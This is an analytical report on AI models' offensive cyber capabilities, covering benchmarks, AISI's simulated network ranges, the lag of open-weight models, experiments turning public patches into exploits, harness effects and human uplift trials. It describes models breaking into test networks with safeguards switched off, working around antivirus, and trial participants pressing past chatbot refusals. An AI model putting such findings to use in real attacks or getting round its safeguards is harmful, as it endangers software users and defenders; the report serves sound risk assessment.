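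A few months later, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra and reported that it scored 100% on ExploitBench, which left the benchmark unable to measure further improvement. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI also reported that the model scored 39.0% on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt from vulnerabilities of the previous three months.

Part of that drop may come from memory, since a model's training text may include discussions of older flaws even if it includes no finished exploits. Newer flaws may also be harder to exploit because developers keep adding protections. Either way, 39.0% is the better estimate of how the model would do against a flaw that became public last month, which is what an attacker faces in the patch gap. On ExploitGym, GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4%. If Epoch AI's ceiling of 65% also applies to OpenAI's test, the model exploited about two thirds of the exploitable flaws.

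OpenAI reported both the 100% and the 39.0% scores itself, and much of the cyber index also relies on results that developers published about their own models. A developer chooses the harness, the number of attempts and the token budget, and each can change a score a lot. Epoch AI took some results from developers' documents and read others off published graphs. The security company XBOW provided scores on a private benchmark whose details Epoch AI couldn't confirm.

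Irregular is a security company that tests AI models for their developers. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on three kinds of short tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at all of the network attacks, up from 94%, and all of the vulnerability research and exploitation tasks, up from 85%. On evasion, which means avoiding detection, it scored 52%, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular also runs CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of complete attacks, on which scores were still low in June. Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of the runs, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 16.6%.

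### How long a task a model can finish

Lyptus Research, a group that studies AI and offensive security, expressed the results as time horizons, measured in human working time. A model with a time horizon of three hours solves half of the tasks that take a human expert three hours, a larger share of shorter tasks and a smaller share of longer ones.

The Lyptus team used seven existing benchmarks, ranging from simple command-line exercises to CyberGym. According to a summary on the site 4o4-ai, they also built a set of 291 tasks, with time estimates that ten offensive security professionals helped calibrate. They tested models from GPT-2, released in 2019, to the best of early 2026.

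agentlab-fun's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that the time horizon doubled every 9.8 months over the whole period and every 5.7 months among models released since 2024. It reached 3.1 to 3.2 hours with GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6. AISI seems to have seen a similar acceleration. According to the site tokenfeed, AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time from eight months to 4.7 in February 2026.

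Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind the closed frontier on this scale. The length of tasks that frontier models can handle has recently doubled every 5.7 months, so GLM-5 could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models could.

The estimate depends heavily on how much work the testers let a model do. When they gave GPT-5.3 Codex another try at the tasks it had failed, with a budget of 10 million tokens, its time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. Some of the gain may be luck, since a second try at failed tasks can only raise a score. At the recent pace, the gain is as much as ten months of progress, which is longer than the lag itself. An attacker who lets an older model work longer might therefore do as well as one who uses the newest model with a tight token budget.

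### AISI's study of July 2026

AISI did the most careful comparison of open-weight and closed models, using both short tasks and a full simulated attack. For the short tasks, it used 70 of the 96 tasks in its collection, which allowed comparison with older models. Of these, 18 were for people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 for those with one to three years' experience, 19 for those with three to ten, and 8 for experts with more than ten. Each model got five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens each.

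At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, the leading models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

On the 32-step range, "The Last Ones", the models ranked in the same order, but the gaps between them were wider. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled, and got about as far overall as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and wasn't at the frontier even when it was new.

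AISI concluded that open-weight models trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It gave the cyber range results less weight because it had few ranges and many short tasks. It also couldn't tell whether a stalled model lacked the security skill for the next step or had lost track of a long plan. This matters to defenders because a better harness might help a model keep track of its plan but probably wouldn't make up for missing skill.

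The nonprofit SaferAI found a similar or smaller lag. In its tests, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on cyber and biological tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Open-weight models were also cheaper to run on the range, but those costs are hard to compare because the runs reached different points. AISI therefore also compared costs on short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro at $0.28. An attacker has little reason to pay for a better model when a cheap one can already do the work.

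### From Kimi K3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

When AISI wrote up that study, it didn't know whether open-weight models would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. No model had completed "The Last Ones" before Mythos Preview, which completed it in 3 of 10 runs. GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 (Axios, *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*, 2026). In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 runs. That version also completed AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 (Shah, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, 2026).

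In July, the open-weight model Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. One of its ten runs completed the whole range, about three months after the first closed model did so. UK AISI and CAISI say this shows that Kimi K3 can attack a small, weakly defended network by itself once somebody has given it initial access. However, it still couldn't finish a single exploit on ExploitBench.

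By December, AISI had three harder ranges and a stronger open-weight model to test on them. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AISI gave both models the same harness and standard hacking tools, and no internet connection. AISI tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards off and Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offers it to customers.

The table gives the number of complete attacks on each range. It includes the two OpenAI models that AISI tested on the hardest range.

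| Range | What the model faces | Open-weight model | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 32 steps, weak defences, a planted route | Kimi K3: 1 of 10 | Mythos Preview, newer version: 6 of 10 |
| Doing Life | 23 steps from inside the network, with antivirus on every machine and a planted route | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 3 of 10 | Mythos 5: 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced | A start from outside with no password, patched machines, one vulnerable website | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 1 of 10 | Mythos 5: 0 of 10 |
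| Zero Energy | Stronger security, no planted route | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 0 of 12 | Mythos 5: 0 of 12; GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11; GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro's three successes in ten runs, against two for the other model, don't show that it is better. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and two with a rate from about 3% to 56%. The average progress on Doing Life, step 20 against step 19, is stronger evidence that the models are close. AISI didn't test exploit development this time, where earlier open-weight models had been furthest behind.

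Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that each successful run by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. An attacker also has to pay for failed runs. If those cost the same, a completed attack costs about $140 on Doing Life, at a success rate of 3 in 10, and about $420 on the advanced version, at 1 in 10.

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy range, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI worked with the security firm SpecterOps and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI had left a weak route for the model to find in its earlier ranges but left none in this one, and the experts who reviewed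 the network knew of no way through.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every run they completed, with safeguards off and no human help. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its best run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, failed every time, though AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

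The gap between the best closed models and Kimi K3.1 Pro on this range was nearly as wide as a test can show, and unlike the small difference on Doing Life, it is far too large to be luck. Twelve successes in twelve runs imply a true success rate of about 74% or higher, while no successes in twelve imply a rate of about 26% or lower.

The two Astra models also formed hypotheses about the network, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this behaviour in its ranges before. It considers its results consistent with OpenAI's judgement that both models reach the "Critical" threshold, the highest level of danger in OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI explains that a model can reach this threshold by carrying out a new kind of attack from start to finish against a hardened target, given only a high-level goal.

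It is debatable whether Zero Energy counts as a hardened target. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they effectively started with the foothold of an attacker already inside the network. The result is therefore more informative about moving through a network than about breaking into one, and AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version. Irregular saw no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets, but it and AISI may define "hardened" differently.

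### What the ranges leave out

The biggest omission from AISI's newer ranges, as from "The Last Ones", is a security team. Doing Life has antivirus software, which both models worked around, and Zero Energy has other automated controls, but no one resets a password or disconnects a machine when something looks wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted more than 15 hours. A company that monitors its network around the clock would be more likely to notice an attack in that time than one that leaves its alerts until Monday morning.

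Irregular's evasion score comes closest to measuring this missing factor. It barely changed between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, although Sol never succeeded on Zero Energy and Astra succeeded in every completed run. Models may therefore be getting better at attacking much faster than at hiding. A single score from one company is weak evidence, but it suggests that monitoring is still worth the money against the strongest models.

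Other omissions could make the ranges either easier or harder than real networks. The ranges are smaller than most corporate networks and have no cloud services, so a model has less to search but also fewer ways in. They also have no real employees or internet access, so the model can't trick anyone into giving up a password or look up a published exploit. "The Last Ones" and both versions of Doing Life each contain a deliberately built attack route, whereas a real attacker can't be sure one exists.

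A range also gives the attacker a single target. Criminals who don't care whom they rob can try to break into a thousand companies and succeed at the few that are badly defended. A model that fails against Zero Energy but completes Doing Life three times in ten could still be very useful to them. A state that wants the files of a particular laboratory can't choose an easier victim, so the difference between Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6.2 Astra matters much more to it.

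### Token budgets, tuning and the real lag

AISI says its July set-up probably underestimated open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from each one. Different models work best with different instructions and harnesses. Attackers who download a model can adjust both, and can train it further on security tasks.

Token limits may add to the underestimate. A model that thinks at length uses more tokens than one that plans in a few words, so it may reach a limit of 100 million tokens before it has shown what it can do. The same token budget also costs very different amounts for different models. One range run with Opus 4.6 costs about $85, enough for about 70 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro at $1.19 each. The extra runs would help if the cheaper model fails by chance, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step.

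AISI and CAISI tested the closed models with their safeguards switched off, an advantage that members of the public don't get. For someone who can't get around those safeguards, a closed model's practical lead is smaller than the measured one, and a downloaded model may already be the best available for some attack tasks.

These points suggest that the published figures overstate how long defenders have. The measured lag has been fairly stable. Lyptus Research, AISI and Barry all put it between 4 and 7 months. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about four and a half months behind Mythos 5, counting to its launch on Moonshot's service rather than to the publication of its weights. Open-weight models are somewhat closer in general ability. Epoch AI put that lag at an average of four months since January 2026, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3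 December.

Even if open-weight models stay the same number of months behind the frontier, attackers will gain access to much stronger tools, because the frontier is advancing so fast. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. If the lag stays between 4 and 7 months, an open-weight model that can do what it did to Zero Energy should appear between mid-March and mid-June 2027, or earlier if the lag is counted from GPT-6 Astra. According to Martin, the NCSC also expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

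## Experiments that give different models the same bug or patch

A simulated network tests many skills at once, so when a model gets stuck, it can be hard to tell which skill it lacked. Security companies and AI developers have also run narrower experiments on real software. They give several models the same flaw or published fix and record how far each one gets.

### The AISLE test

In April 2026, Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview as "a watershed moment for security", citing flaws the model had found in widely used software. Two were in operating systems. A 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD let an outsider take complete control of a machine that shared files over the network, and a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD let an outsider crash a machine remotely.

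Within days, the security start-up AISLE tested much cheaper models, most of them open-weight, on the same flaws. Fort reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight models spotted the FreeBSD flaw. The smallest, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, uses 3.6 billion of its weights at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

AISLE gave the models a lot of help. It showed them only the flawed FreeBSD function (a block of code that does one job). It told them that the function handled login data from the network and that the incoming message set one of the lengths involved, then asked them to assess the function for vulnerabilities. Each model answered in a single reply, with no tools and no way to run the code.

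AISLE also told seven of the models which of FreeBSD's protections didn't apply and asked whether an attacker could exploit the flaw. All seven named the right general technique. Mythos's exploit had been too long for the space the flaw provided, so Mythos delivered it in pieces. None of the cheap models proposed this. Several suggested other ways around the limit, which Fort found plausible but didn't test.

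The OpenBSD flaw was much harder, even though the prompt hinted at the kind of arithmetic that caused it. Only gpt-oss-120b, a larger model from the same family as the smallest one tested, explained the whole flaw. Kimi K2 explained part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had rated the severity of the FreeBSD flaw correctly, wrongly described the OpenBSD code as robust.

In another test, AISLE showed more than 25 models a short program that looks vulnerable but isn't. gpt-oss-20b was right, while gpt-oss-120b and the far more expensive Claude Sonnet 4.5 were wrong. (AISLE first ran this test in May 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 has since passed it.) Fort calls this pattern "jagged", meaning that the best model for one security task may do poorly on another.

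### False alarms

A reader, Chase Brower, then gave gpt-oss-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD function. The model reported a vulnerability anyway.

Fort called this a very fair test and ran it on six models, three times each. The models found the flaw in the old code in all 18 runs, but they also reported one in the repaired code in 12 of 18. Only gpt-oss-120b was right about the repaired code every time. Qwen3 32B was wrong once, Mistral's Codestral twice, and gpt-oss-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 in every run. Fort thinks the prompt probably encouraged the models to look for vulnerabilities.

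False alarms are a serious problem because most code is safe. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed, and a model catches all ten but also flags two thirds of the safe ones. Only ten of its 6,670 reports would be right. The false alarm rate on ordinary safe code is probably lower, since a freshly repaired function looks a lot like a flawed one. But even if the model flagged only 5% of the safe functions, somebody would have to check about 50 false alarms for every real flaw.

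Three of the models were wrong every time, so asking the same model again doesn't necessarily help, though asking a different one might. A harness can also run the program and keep only the flaws it triggers. This is the most convincing check, but it requires a model that can trigger the flaws.

### The dispute over the design

The main objection to the AISLE test is that its models were given the flawed code, whereas Mythos had to find the code before it could recognise the flaw. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, a forum thread about the test, compared Mythos's task to finding a needle in a haystack and the other models' task to telling a needle from a single straw.

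Becker and Martin (2026) make the same objection in *You Don't Need Mythos. You Need a System*. They accept that small models can recognise a known kind of flaw in the right context, but call this the easiest step. Mythos had worked through hundreds of files, picked out the relevant code, found the flaw and built a complete exploit.

Fort had already conceded much of this. He wrote that his results were an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan, and that he hadn't shown that open models could find and exploit the flaw from start to finish. But he argued that a well-designed harness narrows the search before it queries the model. Since cheap models can be run on all of the code, he expects many adequate ones to find more bugs than one brilliant model limited to guesses about where the bugs are.

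Anthropic's own harness does narrow the search. Becker and Martin write that Mythos first scored every file from 1 to 5 by how likely an attacker was to reach it. Separate copies of the model then worked through the files, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and another copy checked each finding. But a file is much larger than a function, and Mythos got no hint about the flaw. AISLE's test left out the narrowing, so it can't show that a harness would have given a small model the right function. Another commenter on the thread pointed out that Fort assigned the remaining steps to something other than the model without showing that they worked.

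Becker and Martin's own experiment comes closer to testing this. They work for Theori, which makes Xint Code, a harness for finding flaws. They ran it on four of the programs in Anthropic's announcement, in versions that still contained the flaws, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Both models were already on public sale. Nobody selected functions, wrote special prompts or intervened during the scan.

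Xint Code found the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. It also found what was probably the flaw Anthropic had reported in Firecracker, which Amazon's cloud uses to keep customers apart. It found twelve further flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg.

This is good evidence that finding these flaws didn't require a restricted model. It isn't evidence about tiny models, because Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were among the strongest models on sale. Theori also knew roughly where to look, and pointed Xint Code at the parts of each program that contained the known flaws, about 29,000 lines in OpenBSD's case. Becker and Martin say that Anthropic also chose parts of programs in advance, but Anthropic didn't yet know what flaws they contained.

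AISLE, Theori and Anthropic all have a commercial interest in this argument. AISLE sells a system for finding and fixing flaws, and Fort concludes that the system matters more than the model. That system had already found more than 180 flaws that outsiders confirmed. Theori draws the same conclusion about its own product, while Anthropic sells the model. AISLE did publish the full transcripts of its tests and added the embarrassing false alarms to its own article.

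### What a better harness adds

In *Harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, Iozzo compared open-weight models with Anthropic's Opus, first in Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code and then with an improved harness. The open-weight models trailed Opus on the harder targets, but the improved harness closed most of the gap.

GLM-5.1 did best of the open-weight models and matched Opus in every test. It has the same base model as GLM-5, so the improvement came from post-training, the later stage that trains a model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Iozzo concluded that post-training matters more than a model's architecture. This matters for security because post-training costs far less than building a new base model, and anyone with the weights can do more of it.

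Others report similar results. In APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), the developer of IronCurtain, a free framework for running AI agents, describes a harness that let Opus 4.6, the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM-5.1 reproduce flaws from the Mythos announcement and find new zero-days. In *Beyond Fable*, by the German security consultancy SRLabs, a Qwen model running on a Mac laptop produced about as many findings on two apps as Opus 4.6 did, but only with the right harness. A similar number of findings doesn't mean a similar number were correct, as AISLE's false alarms show.

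Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) tested models on a common flaw in web applications that lets a user open somebody else's records by changing an identifier. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of real flaws that a tool finds with the share of its reports that are right, and is low if either is low. With the same prompt and data, GLM-5.2 scored 39% and Claude Code 32%. Semgrep's own harness scored 53 to 61%. The choice of harness therefore made a bigger difference than the choice between those two models, although Semgrep sells code scanners and so has an interest in that result.

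Small tests of this kind can mislead, though. Hacktron's *Open weight models vs frontier models* describes a test on one program with 15 known flaws, in which DeepSeek V4 found eight, GLM-5.2 seven and Claude Opus 4.8 six. Hacktron guessed that Opus's safeguards interfered, or that its reasoning led it to dismiss real flaws. A difference of one or two flaws in a single program could also be due to chance.

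Frontier models also gain from a better harness. CyberScoop's *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* reports on an Anthropic experiment with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 on 15 open-source projects. Agents working separately found 21 vulnerabilities with 6.5 million tokens, while agents that shared information found 266 with 27 million, about three times as many per token. So a harness that lets a cheap model match an older Opus model doesn't necessarily let it match a frontier model with an equally good harness.

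### XBOW's tests of Mythos

XBOW sells automated penetration tests, attacks that a company orders on its own systems to find weaknesses. It runs many models inside the same harness, so its comparisons isolate the model's effect better than most. Ten XBOW staff tested Mythos Preview before the public could use it (Ziegler, 2026, *Mythos for Offensive Security*).

Their main benchmark uses old versions of open-source web applications with known vulnerabilities. To pass, a model must prove that it can exploit the flaw, using at most 80 actions, such as running a script. Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, the newest model at the time. If Opus had missed 50 out of 100, Mythos would have missed 29. When both models could also read the source code, Mythos missed 55% fewer than Opus.

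The model was strongest at reading code. In tests on the code behind the Chrome browser, it found more real bugs than earlier models and raised fewer false alarms. It was also good at proving that a flaw could be exploited on a running website, but its lead there was smaller. Every model did worse without access to the live site, and losing that access lowered performance more than losing the source code did, even though all the flaws in this benchmark are visible in the code. Real websites also have flaws that are not visible in the code, because they come from settings or from the way safe components fit together.

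Mythos's judgement was mixed. It rejected false alarms better than many earlier models, but it sometimes threw out real flaws because the evidence didn't meet its criteria to the letter. It also tended to overstate how much its findings mattered in practice. Asked whether a script was safe to run without affecting the target site, it was right 77.8% of the time, compared with 81.2% for Opus 4.6 and 90.1% for the small, cheap Haiku 4.5. (XBOW had tuned the prompts for Haiku, so Opus is the fairer comparison.)

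On XBOW's benchmarks, Ziegler found that running GPT-5.5 for longer was often better value for money than using Mythos. Months later, XBOW extended this argument to cheaper models such as GLM-5.2 and Grok 4.5. Ziegler told CyberScoop that these models could now overtake a frontier model if given more time, whereas half a year earlier an open-weight model would have got lost in a long task. A modest improvement in a cheap model can therefore greatly increase what an attacker gets for $100.

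### Why a fix gives the flaw away

Attackers can find a flaw by studying a developer's recent public fix for it. Anyone who compares the old code with the new code can see which lines changed and work out what the old lines allowed. For example, if the new version checks for messages that are too long, the old one presumably accepted them.

Open-source projects such as Firefox often publish the code that fixes a flaw days or weeks before users get the new version. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, describes these changes as ordinary improvements and gives no details of the flaw, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). But it still has to publish the code itself. When the source code is secret, as with Windows, attackers can still compare the old and new versions of the program once the update is out, though this is harder.

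Experts used to need weeks to exploit an "N-day", a flaw whose fix is already public, so everyone else had time to install the fix. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) gives some examples. The WannaCry worm struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft had fixed the flaw it used. The security company Mandiant studied 25 N-days in 2020 and found that attackers had taken a month or more to exploit 16 of them.

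### Anthropic's 18 Firefox patches

Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic measured how much of this delay was left, using 18 security fixes for the part of Firefox that runs code from websites. The median time between publishing a fix and releasing it was 19 days.

Six Claude models each got the changed code, the name of the component, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the program from before and after the fix. The team switched off the models' safeguards and removed Mozilla's own test for the flaw, because it would have revealed too much. The models had no internet access and attacked the component on its own instead of the whole browser.

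The models first had to make the old version crash without crashing the new one, which shows that they understood and triggered the right flaw. Each model had three tries per fix, of three million tokens each. Opus 4.5 succeeded on 2 of the 18 fixes, Opus 4.8 on 11 and Mythos Preview on 14. Mythos Preview took 12 minutes to produce its first crash and had produced 13 after 40 minutes.

The models then had to turn a crash into an exploit that read a secret file, again only on the old version. Mythos built eight exploits in roughly 12 hours. It finished the first in just under an hour, 18 days before Mozilla released the fix for that bug to users. Opus 4.8 built two exploits, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one each, and the other two models built none.

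The team repeated the experiment with 21 fixes for the Windows kernel, for which the models had no source code. Here, an exploit had to give an ordinary user full control of the machine. The table compares the two best models.

| Task | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Crash Firefox's code engine (18 fixes) | 11 | 14 |
| Build an exploit for it | 2 | 8 |
| Crash the Windows kernel (21 fixes) | 15 | 18 |
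| Build an exploit for it | 0 | 8 |

The models were fairly similar at triggering flaws but differed widely at exploiting them. The Firefox result alone, eight against two, could be partly luck, but the Windows results and an earlier Anthropic test that Becker and Martin cite also show a wide gap in exploitation. In that earlier test, Opus 4.6 built a working exploit for Firefox's JavaScript engine about twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times.

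Mythos was also more consistent. When Xiao and colleagues ran 50 trials on each Firefox fix, Mythos triggered seven of the flaws in all 50 trials, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so for only one. This consistency matters to an attacker who may not have time for a second run.

Xiao and colleagues give costs for Windows only. The 18 crashes cost about $2,200 in total, and the eight exploits cost $15,700, or roughly $2,000 each. The 31 minutes that Axios reported for Windows was the time to the first crash, not to a working exploit.

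Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos triggered 13 of those and built a full exploit for one that Microsoft had rated unlikely to be exploited. Some companies use these ratings to decide what to patch first, but the ratings reflect what human attackers would find difficult.

### Epoch AI's attack on Firefox with an open-weight model

In June, only a restricted model seemed to be good at building exploits from fixes. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. A month later, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 was strong at building complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview had been. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI's experiment on Firefox supports the finding.

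*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes the attack that Lee reported. GLM-5.3 had to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking or downloading anything. It broke all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information that was public when each came out. It had up to 48 hours for each attempt, and the fastest success took 12 hours.

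GLM-5.3's task was in some ways harder than the one Mythos had faced. According to KIberblick, GLM-5.3 got the browser, some simple tools and an instruction to look for fixes that hadn't yet reached users. It then had to work out without help which of Mozilla's changes were security fixes. It also attacked the complete browser, with its other protections in place.

In another way, GLM-5.3's task was easier, because it could choose whichever fix looked most promising, while Xiao and colleagues counted how many of 18 particular fixes each model could exploit. The two experiments don't show which model is better. The freedom to choose is realistic, though, because an attacker needs only one working route.

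Published fixes weren't enough against the most recent versions, where the model also needed a separate flaw that nobody had published. KIberblick reports that the model found this flaw again in every attempt. Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159, on 27 October, after Epoch AI reported it. So Epoch AI was partly measuring the discovery of a zero-day, which a shorter patch gap wouldn't have prevented. But if a public model finds the same flaw every time, a defender who runs the model before attackers do can find it too.

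Each version cost about $1,000, not counting preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including early tests and a realistic offline environment. A real attacker could skip some of that, but probably not all of it.

An attacker also needs more than the exploit. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, points out that somebody still has to set up such a page and get Firefox users to visit it. Xiao and colleagues list choosing targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection as further steps. None of these patch experiments measured how well a model does that work.

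### Where a stronger model still matters

"Cheap" here describes two very different kinds of model. A model small enough to run on a laptop can recognise many flaws in code that someone has picked out for it. GLM-5.3 is cheap compared with hiring an expert, but it was the best open-weight model of its time, and nobody has shown a laptop model doing what it did to Firefox.

The case for using a restricted model to find flaws is fairly weak. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 found the showcase flaws when run in a good harness, and Iozzo's results suggest that large open-weight models can get close to Opus. Epoch AI reached a similar view in June. It thought Mythos Preview was clearly better at building exploits, but was unsure how much better it was at finding flaws on a fixed budget, because Anthropic's partners had also started spending far more on the search.

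Finding a flaw and exploiting it aren't fully separate, however. Epoch AI attributes Mythos's low number of false alarms partly to its skill with exploits, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Fort argues that defenders need exploits much less often than reliable discovery and repair. That is true for the repair itself, but a small team with 500 reports and time for only 20 needs to know which flaws are dangerous. It can pay for a stronger model, or for a harness and experts to sort the reports.

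In April, Fort suggested that open models could reason about exploits but could not make the inventive step needed to complete a difficult one. By October, GLM-5.3 had made that step on Firefox. The stronger models' lead now lies in combining flaws, working at volume and attacking harder targets. Cloudflare, which tried Mythos Preview on its own code, highlighted the model's ability to combine several small flaws into one attack. In November, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reported that OpenAI's restricted model had reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and built 948 working exploits. Those exploits are much more useful to a software company deciding which of the 1,724 flaws to fix first than to a criminal who wants one way into one browser.

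Chrome is the best example of a harder target. Ament and colleagues spent around $100,000 trying the same kind of attack on it with GLM-5.3 and failed, although GPT-5.6-Cyber had helped OpenAI's researchers find two flaws there. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe from open-weight models, because they thought better prompts or a better model might work. They named Kimi K3.1 Pro as a candidate a few days before its weights came out.

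## Trials with people who attack, defend and write code

In the patch experiments and on AISI's cyber ranges, the models worked almost alone. Most attackers and defenders use a model for part of a job, and the model's own score doesn't show how much it helps them. They may not know what to ask for, may not notice a wrong answer, or might have succeeded without the model.

### Scores and uplift

Researchers sometimes use a model's test score to estimate how much it would help people, because testing a model alone costs much less than running a trial with people. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much AI would help human attackers by running models on Cybench's hacking puzzles with no human involved.

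Two experiments in biology show why this is risky. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI got about 17% of computer-based tasks right, compared with about 5% for novices with ordinary internet access. But *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* found that AI made no clear difference when 153 novices worked in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. 5.2% of those with AI completed the work, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

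Both experiments let the control group use the internet, which can greatly affect the measured uplift. Suppose 10% of novices can break into a test server with no help, 30% with a search engine and 35% with a chatbot. If the control group had no internet access, the measured uplift would be 25 percentage points, although the chatbot adds only five points over a search engine.

### Two experiments from 2024

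Meta ran an early hacking trial with Llama 3 405B, its largest open-weight model at the time. According to *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), 62 Meta employees completed it, half of them experts in offensive security and half technical staff without that background. They attempted two simulated attacks, and Meta compared how they did with the model and with only the open internet. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports insignificant uplift for both novices and experts.

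In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 people in four groups and counted who clicked the link. The click rate was 12% for generic phishing emails, 54% for emails written by human experts, 54% for emails that AI researched and wrote by itself, and 56% for AI emails that a person had checked.

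AI more than quadrupled the click rate of generic spam, but its only advantages over an expert were speed and a lower price. The comparison with spam is relevant to a criminal who could never have written a good email, while the comparison with an expert is relevant to a gang that already employs someone who can. With only about 25 people per group, the difference between 54% and 56% is too small to be meaningful.

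### RAND's trial of 2025 chatbots

AISI commissioned a larger hacking trial from RAND, an American research institute. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 157 people took part between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use leading 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the control group had no AI. The tasks formed three attack chains, each leading from the first steps to a complete break-in.

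On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among participants with a technical background. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. These differences were generally not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain them.

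That doesn't rule out the possibility that AI helped. If half the participants were novices, each arm had about 39 novices. A trial of that size would miss a true rise from 30% to 50% slightly more often than detect it.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues suggest it gave them some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. If so, chatbots may do more to increase the number of people who attempt attacks than to improve each attacker's chances. The models' safeguards also hindered participants. Half of the people with AI encountered refusals, and 40% of them had to follow up at least three times.

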